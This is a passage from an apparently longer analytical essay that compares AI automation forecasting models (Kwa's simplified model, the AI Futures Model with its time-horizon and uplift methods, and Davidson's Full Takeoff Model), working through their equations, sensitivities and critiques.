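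The algebra supports the change. Close to full automation, labour per remaining task grows in proportion to S^v, so research production grows as S^(αv) even if chips and staff stay constant. Dividing by S^β gives a software growth rate proportional to S^(αv − β). Software progress can therefore accelerate through its own feedback only if αv is larger than β. In the ranges used, α is at most 0.35 and v at most 0.67, so αv is at most 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. Growth in chips and staff can still speed up software progress for a while, but the feedback from automation can't do it alone. With β = 0.2, the same equations could produce an explosion.

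Two other simplifications push the date earlier. Kwa acknowledges one, the Cobb-Douglas function, which lets plentiful labour make up for scarce compute without limit. The other is that AI finishes a task instantly once it can do the task at all. In the AI Futures Model, AI instead starts somewhat faster than human coders and speeds up over time.

### The median date, and a calculation by hand

Kwa gives the median date for 99% automation as "late 2032" in his opening and "mid-2032" in his list of observations. The difference hardly matters, and he puts little weight on the exact date because he hasn't thought much about the exact parameter values.

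A simplified version shows where such a date comes from. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and hold growth constant at 5x a year for software efficiency and 2.6x for compute. Effective compute then grows 13-fold a year, or 2.565 in natural-log units. The odds are 0.6 at 37.5% automation and 99 at 99% automation, so they must rise by a factor of 165, which is 5.106 in natural-log units. Each unit of log odds costs 1/v units of effective compute:

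years to 99% = 5.106 × (1/v) ÷ 2.565

| Years from January 2026 to reach | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 2.85 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 99.9% | 4.3 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
| 99.99% | 5.7 | 10.8 | 15.9 |

At the middle slowness of 2.85, going from 90% to 99% takes about 2.7 years and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 2.6. Each further "nine" takes another 2.6 years and requires about 700 times as much effective compute, because it divides the remaining human work by ten. Under the same assumptions about AI, a forecast that requires 99.9% automation instead of 99% therefore gives a date about 2.6 years later.

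In the middle column, automation reaches 99% in September 2031, about a year before Kwa's median. The dates differ mainly because growth isn't constant in his model. Compute and staff both grow more slowly after 2029. Automation speeds up software growth by adding research labour, while diminishing returns slow it by making each improvement harder.

Stepping both equations forward with every uncertain input at its midpoint gives a date in late 2032 or early 2033, depending on when in 2029 compute growth slows. Software growth falls from fivefold a year to a little over fourfold by the end of 2028, and to less than threefold during 2032. The hand calculation also gives a single date for each value of slowness, whereas Kwa's other inputs spread the dates out.

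In most of Kwa's simulations, software efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold by 2035, though he elsewhere gives the upper figure as 100 million. Research production rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold. In the midpoint run it rises roughly 600-fold, with compute contributing a factor of about 110 and labour, including AI's contribution, a factor of only about 5. Kwa explains that compute growth has the larger impact on research output because the small exponent on labour shrinks the effect of the large amount of labour that automation adds.

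### Why two inputs dominate

Kwa's sensitivity plot shows how the median year of 99% automation changes with each input while the others are sampled from their prior ranges. High β and high automation slowness delay the date most, and the other inputs have modest effects. His description could mean either that he grouped existing runs by the input's value or that he reran the model with that input fixed. With independent inputs, both methods give the same lines apart from noise.

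In the hand calculation, moving automation slowness from one end of its range to the other shifts the date by 5.4 years, because slowness multiplies the whole distance from the starting automation fraction to the target. Moving the starting fraction from 25% to 50% shifts the date by only 1.2 years at middle slowness, because it shortens that distance without changing the slowness.

Diminishing returns have a large effect because software improves so much during a run. When S has risen by a factor of k, research production must rise by a factor of k^β to keep software growing at the same rate.

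| β | Research production needed to keep pace after a 10,000-fold software gain |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 times |
| 0.65 | 400 times |
| 1 | 10,000 times |

Research production grows by a factor of hundreds or a few thousand by 2035 in most of Kwa's runs. That is far more than enough if β is 0.3 and far too little if β is 1. But a high β can't delay the date forever, because effective compute also grows whenever companies buy more chips.

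Labour's share of research makes little difference because, as Kwa explains, labour and compute both grow quickly. In the hand calculation at middle slowness, automation reaches 90% after three years. By then, human labour has grown eightfold, labour per remaining task 50-fold, and compute 18-fold. If α + ζ is 0.9, research production has risen 15-fold with labour's share at its minimum of 0.12, and 18-fold with the share at its maximum of 0.35. The share would matter a great deal if companies stopped buying chips and compute stood still.

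The plot shows little about the inputs that Kwa gives as single values. One of these is today's software growth, which he lists as fivefold a year, even though he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind the date (the other is how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks). The halving times of 9 to 16 months in the studies behind GATE imply growth of only 1.7x to 2.5x a year. Those studies cover earlier years, and progress may have sped up since. But using their figures in the hand calculation at middle slowness moves 99% automation from 5.7 years away to between 7.7 and 9.9, a longer delay than any the starting automation fraction can cause.

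### The claim about 2036

After trying variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa concluded that every reasonable model would put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036, though he allows that progress might hit a wall or someone might slow it on purpose. He cites the sensitivity plot, where the median date stays before 2036 unless automation slowness exceeds 3.6, and is still 2034 when β is 0.9. He infers that a date after 2036 would need both high slowness and high β.

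That doesn't follow, because each point on the plot is a median over runs in which all the other inputs vary. If the median is 2036 at a slowness of 3.6, half of the runs with that slowness arrive later, and many of them have an ordinary β. If the triangular distribution peaks in the middle of its range, about 10% of draws have a slowness above 3.6. More than half of those runs arrive in 2036 or later, which is at least 5% of all runs, and some runs with lower slowness do too.

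A combination of moderately high values can also delay 99% automation to around the start of 2036. The equations give that date with slowness at 3.3, β at 0.8 and the other inputs at their midpoints. Roughly one draw in five exceeds that slowness, and one in six exceeds that β. Dates after 2036 are a minority in Kwa's model. The medians for single inputs don't show how large a minority, but Kwa could find out by counting the runs.

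The claim's exceptions also cover much of what people disagree about. Kwa uses "a wall" to mean something like compute and labour growth slowing around 2030, with no architectural breakthroughs and no new way for companies to spend resources usefully. His own model already includes the slowdown in compute and labour growth, which starts after 2029. Whether the rest will happen is a large part of what a sceptic about early dates would want the forecast to address. He also reports that the AI Futures Model can put the Automated Coder as late as 2049 under one setting for time horizons, so the claim depends on that setting being unreasonable.

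When a LessWrong commenter said the model seemed implausibly confident, Kwa replied that his all-things-considered views are "definitely more uncertain" than its results and that he has no well-considered probabilities to offer. Another commenter objected to the assumption that a more precise model is better, given how uncertain the future seems. Kwa answered that modellers shouldn't artificially widen a model's ranges to match a vaguer overall belief, because a mismatch between the two more likely comes from factors outside the model. The commenter replied that precise models tend to make people overconfident, so it would be wiser to err towards including the uncertainty.

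### Objections to the structure

Some forum commenters questioned the equations as well as the ranges. One replaced the Cobb-Douglas function with a more general one in which a shortage of labour or compute can hold research back. In the most extreme version, research production equals whichever of the two is smaller. The commenter had expected this to be crucial but found that it delayed the date by perhaps two years.

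Kwa's note defends its use of Cobb-Douglas. The AI Futures Model avoids that function because it implies infinite progress if one input becomes infinite while the other stays constant. Kwa doesn't find this so implausible, since an unlimited workforce could do the training calculations by hand. His more practical argument is that the function's behaviour at extreme ratios of compute to labour matters little, because the ratio changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the relevant years and stays near its starting value in runs that reach 99% automation around 2034. One of the AI Futures Model's developers accepted Cobb-Douglas as a reasonable approximation for Kwa's model, but pointed out that the argument fails once AI can do all of the coding, as it can in the AI Futures Model.

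The commenter who had tested the bottleneck then switched off software progress by making β so large that S never changed. Automation still reached 99% by 2045. Calculating the date with slowness and starting automation at their midpoints gives a slightly later result, about 2050. Either way, the assumed growth in chips and the assumed curve are enough to produce near-complete automation by mid-century without any improvement in algorithms. Sorting the runs could not have shown this, because compute follows the same path in every run.

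Kwa chose the logistic curve because it is the simplest function that maps any number to a fraction between 0 and 1, and because it matches the intuition that once AI does more than half of the work, each further unit of progress should automate a constant share of what remains. Another commenter noted that this is nearly the same as a power law, in which the share of tasks AI can't do falls in proportion to effective compute raised to the power v. The commenter thought existing evidence gave this some support, but was uneasy that effective compute leaves out the data needed to train AI on real tasks.

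Most of the range up to 99% automation is above any level that anyone has observed. If the last tasks are unusually hard, the curve could flatten with no sign of this at 40% or 50%. For example, doubling automation slowness above 90% adds 2.7 years to the middle case of the hand calculation. Kwa agreed with his critics that the curve's shape is very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

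He also tried a rough check of the slope against the past, although he writes that a proper backtest is probably infeasible because AI automated so little before 2025. If AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and could do 37.5% a year later, the log odds rose by at least 0.876 in that year. The hand calculation at middle slowness gives a similar rise of 0.90 a year.

But the match rests on weak evidence. Kwa derived the 37.5% from an uplift of 1.6 on the AI Futures Model's website, and one of that model's developers told him the uplift was out of date and should have been 1.8, which implies an automation fraction of 44%. If the line starts at 20%, it reaches 99% 5.8 years after January 2026 with the old figure and 4.1 years after with the new one. Correcting one guess about current uplift by 0.2 therefore makes the date 1.7 years earlier.

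## A detailed simulation: the AI Futures Model and its time-horizon input

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner published the AI Futures Model, the 33-parameter simulation that Kwa simplified. It treats coding and research taste as separate skills, and it uses the growth of METR's time horizons, which Kwa deliberately left out, to estimate when coding will be automated. Measurements support only some of the model's inputs, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that the rest are intuitive guesses.

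### What a time horizon measures

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The AI Futures Model uses the 80% time horizon, which is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The 50% horizon, where the curve crosses 50%, is longer. An 80% horizon of one hour means that the AI succeeds about four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the AI takes.

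Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR's original report, from early 2025, found that they doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and every three and a half months over 2024 and 2025 alone.

Kokotajlo considers this trend the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding, but relying on it so heavily makes him nervous. The people who set the human times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did so for shorter ones, so human time isn't quite the same measure across the scale. The curve fitting can also lower a system's horizon when the system improves. If an AI starts to succeed at a few very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and can cross 80% at a shorter task length than before. Kokotajlo guesses that these problems make little difference in practice.

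He is more worried about cost. Measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks and people to complete them while being timed, so the expense grows exponentially along with the horizons. In December 2025 he feared that METR would have more or less given up measuring them by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing exponentially or had begun to grow faster than that, and the model's dates depend heavily on which is true.

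### From time horizon to Automated Coder

METR's own simple extrapolation extends the trend along the calendar. The AI Futures Model extends it along effective compute instead, so that the date can move later if companies run short of chips or staff, and earlier if AI speeds up research. It works as follows:

1. The developers estimate the effective compute behind each point on METR's trend, which gives the time horizon as a function of effective compute.
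2. They extend that function to the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need. This gives the effective compute that the milestone requires.
3. They fit a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve reaches 100% at the level from step 2 and matches their estimate of today's coding uplift.
4. The program runs forward from the present. At each step it calculates the company's coding labour from the automated share, combines that labour with the chips available for experiments, and updates software efficiency and effective compute.

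The model uses time horizons only in its first two steps, so all the uncertainty about what they mean affects the forecast through a single number, the effective compute required for an Automated Coder.

The fourth step gives automation a larger effect than Kwa's model does at first, and a smaller one later. Suppose AI does half of the coding tasks instantly. Kwa counts that as doubling the labour. In the AI Futures Model, a surplus on one task can make up slightly for a shortage on another, and the same automation is equivalent to having about 2.8 times as many coders. But adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns, so the model takes roughly the square root of that number, and coding goes about 1.7 times as fast.

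Once coding speeds up, a shortage of chips for running experiments limits research. One of the model's inputs is how fast research would go if coding labour were unlimited. The developers' 90% range for this input is 2 to 201 times the present speed.

### From coding to research

After the Automated Coder, progress in the model depends mainly on research taste, which here covers setting directions and learning from results as well as choosing experiments. The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and the top researcher's, at the 99.9th percentile, at about 3.7, so one experiment chosen by the top researcher is worth about 3.7 chosen by the median one. The top researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5.

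In the model, AI's research taste, measured in standard deviations, rises as effective compute grows. AI replaces the company's researchers as its taste surpasses theirs, and the company's overall taste is the average of the AI and the people who remain. This average improves slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on AI's judgement.

The time between automating coding and automating research therefore depends on how good AI's research taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, how quickly that taste improves, and how much coding automation has sped up research by then. With Kokotajlo's settings, coding is about ten times as fast in May 2030, and AI's taste at that point matches that of the median researcher at an AI company. This second stage depends on a judgement supported by much less data than METR's trend provides for the first stage.

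### How the milestones differ from 99% of tasks

The model defines the Automated Coder as an AI that, if brought back to the present day, would let an AI company dismiss all its human coders and still work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The company may spend 5% of its compute on running the AI. The later updates describe this milestone more simply as the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

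The Automated Coder milestone can be stricter than automating 99% of coding tasks. A company whose AI does 99% of them still needs people for the rest, and in the AI Futures Model, coding output falls to zero if any necessary task is left undone. But the milestone covers only coding. An Automated Coder might be bad at choosing which experiments to run, so it could arrive well before AI can do 99% of AI research, the threshold in Kwa's forecast.

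The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that qualifies as an Automated Coder and, using 1% of the company's compute, also matches a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the company's best researcher. Counting the tasks an AI can do wouldn't capture the second requirement, because an AI with mediocre research taste can produce an answer for every task in the research process and still waste most of the experiments.

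Neither milestone covers the wider economy. The model's milestone for that is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a working test, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half of the country's AI chips.

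### Doublings that get easier

The most disputed input is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", d. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as much growth in effective compute as the previous one. Growth is exponential if d is 1, because every doubling is equally hard, and superexponential (faster than any exponential) if d is below 1, because each doubling is easier than the last.

Constant shrinkage has a dramatic consequence, which is easiest to see in calendar time. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

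T × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds T / (1 − d). Infinitely many doublings fit within that time, so the horizon reaches any finite length before it ends.

The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, started from a time horizon of 15 minutes. It assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months and each later one 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings therefore approaches a limit of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The table uses a 2,000-hour working year and excludes any speed-up from AI doing research.

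| Horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | 5.0 | 23 | 18 |
| One working week | 7.3 | 33 | 24 |
| One working year | 13.0 | 58 | 34 |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 100 working years | 19.6 | 88 | 39 |
| Any length | no limit | never | 45 |

Raising the required time horizon from one year to 100 years delays the milestone by two and a half years if each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time, but by only six months if each doubling is faster than the last. Sorting by one input hides this interaction, which matters because the required horizon is so uncertain. In the December model, Kokotajlo's median requirement was three years and Lifland's was roughly 125 years. Under the table's assumptions, that difference moves the milestone by two years if growth is exponential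 and by four months if doublings get faster.

The December model measures the same series in effective compute, so the limit is an amount of further progress with no fixed date. If companies stopped buying chips and improving algorithms, horizons would stop growing, whatever the value of d.

### An input worth two decades

In his note for METR, Kwa reports that changing this one factor, d, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The later date comes from setting d to 1, which is an ordinary choice because it continues the exponential trend in effective compute.

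Other people have found smaller effects with other settings. A forum user who set the factor to 1 on the model's website got 2042. When Kokotajlo switched to an exponential trend and kept his other inputs fixed, his date moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent systems, about four months, it moved back to 2030. His low horizon requirement probably explains much of the difference from 2049, because he needs fewer doublings and so his date is delayed less when each one stays as hard as the last. But he wasn't sure that he should hold the requirement fixed. He thought someone who believes in an exponential trend must mean something different by a long horizon and might need a different threshold.

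In the developers' own sensitivity analysis, which one of them linked to in a forum discussion, the same factor is one of the three inputs that matter most for when the Automated Coder arrives. The other two are the present doubling time and the horizon requirement. After that milestone, the time to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves. Several other inputs can stretch that interval beyond six and a half years, including the gap in taste between median and top researchers and the loss of speed when a company has a tenth of the chips for experiments. The main sliders on the website control the five most influential inputs across both periods. Users can also switch off whole parts of the model with checkboxes, to test its structure as well as its numbers.

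The developers correlated some of the randomly drawn inputs. In runs where coding ability improves quickly, research taste also tends to improve quickly, so sorting the runs by either input would capture some of the effect of the other.

Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the value of d, and that estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates much further. He has argued that existing guesses about uplift are already evidence against 2049. Extending the slope from his rough check against 2025 gives 95% automation at a time horizon of about 14 years, far shorter than the 125 years in Lifland's settings. One of the developers replied that he doubted uplift would give much tighter estimates, because so little is known about its current level or the shape of its trend. The two later agreed that uplift might plausibly be the better guide by the end of 2026.

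### The curve behind AI 2027

The April 2025 forecast was for a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. A superhuman coder would, on its own, match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast, and each came in 30 copies. The developers used two forecasting methods. One extrapolated METR's time horizons, and the other combined benchmark trends with estimates of the remaining gaps. In the first method, they put roughly 40% of their probability on exponential growth and 40% on the shrinking doubling times in the table.

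A computational physicist who went through the code posted a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that the superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or the requirement. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number as the horizon, because the date is past the point where the curve ends. He accepted that the developers could still use the curve as an approximation over a short period, but he thought a curve with such odd properties needed strong evidence, and he found none.

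Another reader of the code had replaced the initial time horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. The change has so little effect because each doubling takes less time than the last. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. With shrinking doubling times, the lower start delays a one-year horizon by only 11 months, since almost all the extra doublings take very little time.

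The program also had a more ordinary fault in its sampling. It varied the first doubling time from run to run but held the starting horizon and the 10% shrinkage constant, so neither contributed to the spread of dates. Lifland later let the shrinkage vary.

The developers had offered several reasons for expecting easier doublings, and the critic went through them:

- **Public release dates.** Companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, which the developers thought made the case for superexponential growth stronger. The critic showed that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.
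- **Difficulty of long tasks.** The developers thought that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because fewer new skills come in. The critic doubted this for AI in particular, since there are far more worked examples of short jobs to learn from.
- **Recent speed.** Horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025. That could equally mean a faster exponential, or a one-time gain from new training methods.

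The December model retains the remaining argument. If AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some date, which exponential growth can't produce. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish whether the date is 2029 or 2060, or whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Kokotajlo mentions a sudden jump as an alternative to a smooth curve.

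Early data can barely distinguish the table's two curves. Starting from 15 minutes, they give horizons of 95 and 115 minutes after one year, a difference well within the noise of a trend built on a handful of models. After two years they give 10 and 38 hours. Kokotajlo thought the recent acceleration was probably not the start of the upward bend, because other benchmarks had sped up too and nobody expected those to become infinite. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and that they couldn't keep expanding it at that pace.

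In their reply to the critique, the developers conceded several communication errors and awarded its author $500 under their bounty programme. They agreed that their "exponential" case was really superexponential once automation began to speed up research, and that it might be better to drop RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks used in the second method. They didn't accept that the model was too complicated, and one of them argued that a forecast should include a best guess for every factor that matters.

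### Why the date moved by three to five years

With median inputs, the time-horizon method of April 2025 put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The December model, also with Lifland's median inputs, gives December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the larger difference, of about five years:

| Change | Approximate delay |
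|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Chips for experiments added as an input to research | 1 year |

Three of the five years came from changes in how the model represents research, while 0.6 of a year came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the developers had predicted.

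The largest change includes a correction for diminishing returns. The earlier model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency (S) would permanently grow twice as fast, halving the time needed for all remaining software progress. In the equation that this model shares with Kwa's, S′ / S = R / S^β, doubling research production (R) doubles the growth rate only at first. If R was already growing steadily, the lasting effect is that software efficiency is 2^(1/β) times what it would otherwise have been. At β = 0.65 that factor is about 2.9, or eight months of progress when software efficiency grows fivefold a year.

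The developers also found that they had overestimated how much early AI speeds up research. In the old program, AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, already had half of the final uplift on a logarithmic scale. If the final uplift were 100, AI at the halfway point would have made research ten times as fast. Half of the overestimate came from a bug and half from an optimistic choice of method.

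The April model's distribution of dates did not account for these mistakes. The December model gives only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the April model's median date.

### New data and changed assumptions in 2026

The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shifted the forecasts earlier instead. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

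Part of this came from new data. METR's updated measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, showed a faster trend, and three recently tested models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) had continued the pace seen since 2024. The developers therefore shortened their estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They still had to judge how far to shorten it, because that depends on how much weight to give the recent models relative to the long-run trend.

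Kokotajlo also changed his assumption about the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs, cutting it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement establishes the required horizon, so he was reinterpreting the scale.

By a rough calculation, about two-thirds of Kokotajlo's revision came from the measured trend and one-third from the lower requirement. In April 2026, late 2029 was about three and a half years away. Multiplying that by 4/5.5, the ratio of the new doubling time to the old, gives late 2028. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, worth at most six months, and brings the date to about mid-2028.

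The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, changed the dates only slightly but rebuilt the method. The developers thought time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as the sole basis for the forecast, for much the same reasons Kwa had given. It was unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people strongly disagreed about d. The developers added two other ways of estimating the effective compute required, one from coding uplift and one from revenue. Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the program mixes the resulting distributions. Uplift gets the most weight.

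A three-input version of the uplift method gives similar results to the full one. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra output due to AI, doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The extra output must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

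| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at the milestone | 25 | September 2028 |

Of the values tried for present uplift, 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, and 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey. The full model puts the final uplift at 32 in its median case. Final uplift, the counterpart of the horizon requirement, now moves the date by less than four months. Most of the uncertainty is now in present uplift, which researchers can at least try to measure today.

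In the full model, the extra output grows somewhat faster than exponentially near the milestone, because the automation curve reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. The developers expect this faster growth to matter much less here than it does for time horizons, where the whole disagreement is about tasks far longer than any yet tested.

In the revenue method, the developers relate the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and then guess what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The index is currently rising 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold annual revenue growth, but the developers expect a slowdown and use median growth rates of five to seven times a year. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company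 devotes to customers, so it is a less direct measure of coding ability.

Some of the August changes had little to do with new evidence. The program now accounts for the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms take effect, which slows progress after the Automated Coder. The developers removed an approximation that ignored AI's present contribution to research and made the milestone arrive too early. They also specified that the dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back, which earlier forecasts had left unclear. New data from a forthcoming evaluation of research taste led Lifland to raise by about a tenth his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The projections of compute and staff were unchanged from December.

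Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the date, since he chose the inputs before calculating the answers, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts. He chose all three sets of inputs himself, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs. All three methods also rely on the same projection of effective compute, so an error in it would shift all three dates in the same direction.

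Another AI Futures Project post, dated 10 November 2026, is titled *Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In the model, the intelligence explosion begins only once AI has automated both coding and research, so a 2027 date would move the Automated Coder earlier again, by at least several months from Kokotajlo's April median.

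## Simulations of the whole economy: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Models of the whole economy calculate the future supply of chips, which Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model take from outside projections. Whole-economy models also have to cover many more kinds of work, not only research.

Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023. Many of its inputs are now out of date, so its forecasts are mostly of historical interest, but its structure is still in use. Epoch AI's GATE uses the model's method for converting effective compute into automation, and a 2025 forecast was made with the whole model after changing two of its inputs.

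### A training requirement, a gap and a speed

The model starts with a training requirement, which is the amount of computation needed to train AI for all cognitive tasks with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median is 10³⁶ FLOP. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴, so effective compute had to grow by 11.5 orders of magnitude. He took his range, with small changes, from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computation needed to train something like a human brain. AI Futures Project points out that GATE's requirement comes from the same method. Both requirements are therefore based on an analogy with biology, and nobody has measured them.

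The second input is the effective compute gap, the factor in effective compute between AI able to do 20% of tasks and AI able to do 100%. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, which puts 20% automation at 10³² FLOP, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. His evidence points in several directions:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. He guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.
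- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", he gets 120 points from a brain ten times the size, which suggests a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude.
- Companies may find it awkward to automate half of a job. If so, AI that can profitably take over 20% of tasks is already close to AI that can take over all of them, and the gap is small.
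- Some tasks may require training on month-long projects instead of ten-second ones. That alone could add five orders of magnitude.

The third part is how fast effective compute grows. Investment rises slowly until AI can automate about 6% of tasks. Companies and governments then "wake up" to its potential and spend much more. World spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the largest training run takes a growing share of those chips until it reaches a cap. Research spending improves the technology at rates Davidson estimated from past data. Each doubling of cumulative research spending yields about five doublings of computation per dollar for hardware, but only 1.25 doublings of efficiency for software.

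Human investment alone raises effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by 0.4 a year once the share of chips reaches its cap. At those rates, a rough calculation gives eight years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude. The full simulation includes more delays and gives 12 years. When AI also helps with research and production, crossing the gap takes about five years.

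How much AI raises output depends on the tasks it can't yet do. If AI does a share x of all tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), the same factor that Kwa's model applies to labour. Output rises further as companies run more AI on the automated tasks, but a surplus on those tasks only partly makes up for a shortage on the others. With Davidson's best guess of how far it does so, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters by between 4 and 64.

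Machines and buildings also limit output. Davidson's "wild guess" is that world output would rise only about sixfold if AI did all cognitive work in unlimited quantities but nobody built more equipment.

### Ten thousand runs

In his 10,000 runs, Davidson correlated the training requirement with other inputs, and spending growth in each area of AI with growth in the others. A high training requirement tends to come with a wide gap, because the last tasks might need a compute-intensive kind of training that the first 20% don't. A low requirement tends to come with faster investment growth, since spending starts from a lower base.

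Some combinations contradict the evidence available in 2023. If the training requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap is six orders of magnitude, AI trained with 10²⁴ FLOP should already have been able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. The program rejects any draw implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. It then redraws everything except the training requirement, because Cotra had already adjusted that range for the same evidence. Wide gaps fail this test more often than narrow ones, so the median gap falls from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

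Davidson ran the simulation twice, the second time for readers who thought his training requirement too high:

| Share of runs that have arrived | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 2024.8 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

These are dates by which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks in the general economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly later median of 2045 for the main version.

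Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude makes the 10th percentile less than three years earlier, the median almost ten years earlier and the 80th percentile 26 years earlier. The runs with early dates change little because their requirements were already low. Disagreement about the requirement therefore mostly affects how much probability to give to late dates.

Some of the runs with early automation dates have already turned out wrong. In the version with the lower requirement, nearly a tenth of runs reach full automation before the end of 2026.

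### A ranking for the interval, not the date

From his one-at-a-time analysis, Davidson ranked the most important inputs as follows:

1. The training requirement.
2. The effective compute gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, meaning how far short of double speed research falls when the number of researchers doubles.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier research tasks are to automate than other cognitive tasks.
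6. How strongly the tasks AI can't do hold back research.
7. How far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

This ranking measures effects on the number of years between 20% and 100% automation. It doesn't directly measure effects on the date of 100% automation. For the gap, the effect on the number of years and the effect on the date have opposite signs.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose full automation requires 12 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then 2.5 times as fast, roughly the average speed-up Davidson found from automation.

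| Gap, in orders of magnitude | Years until 20% | Years from 20% to 100% | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1.6 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
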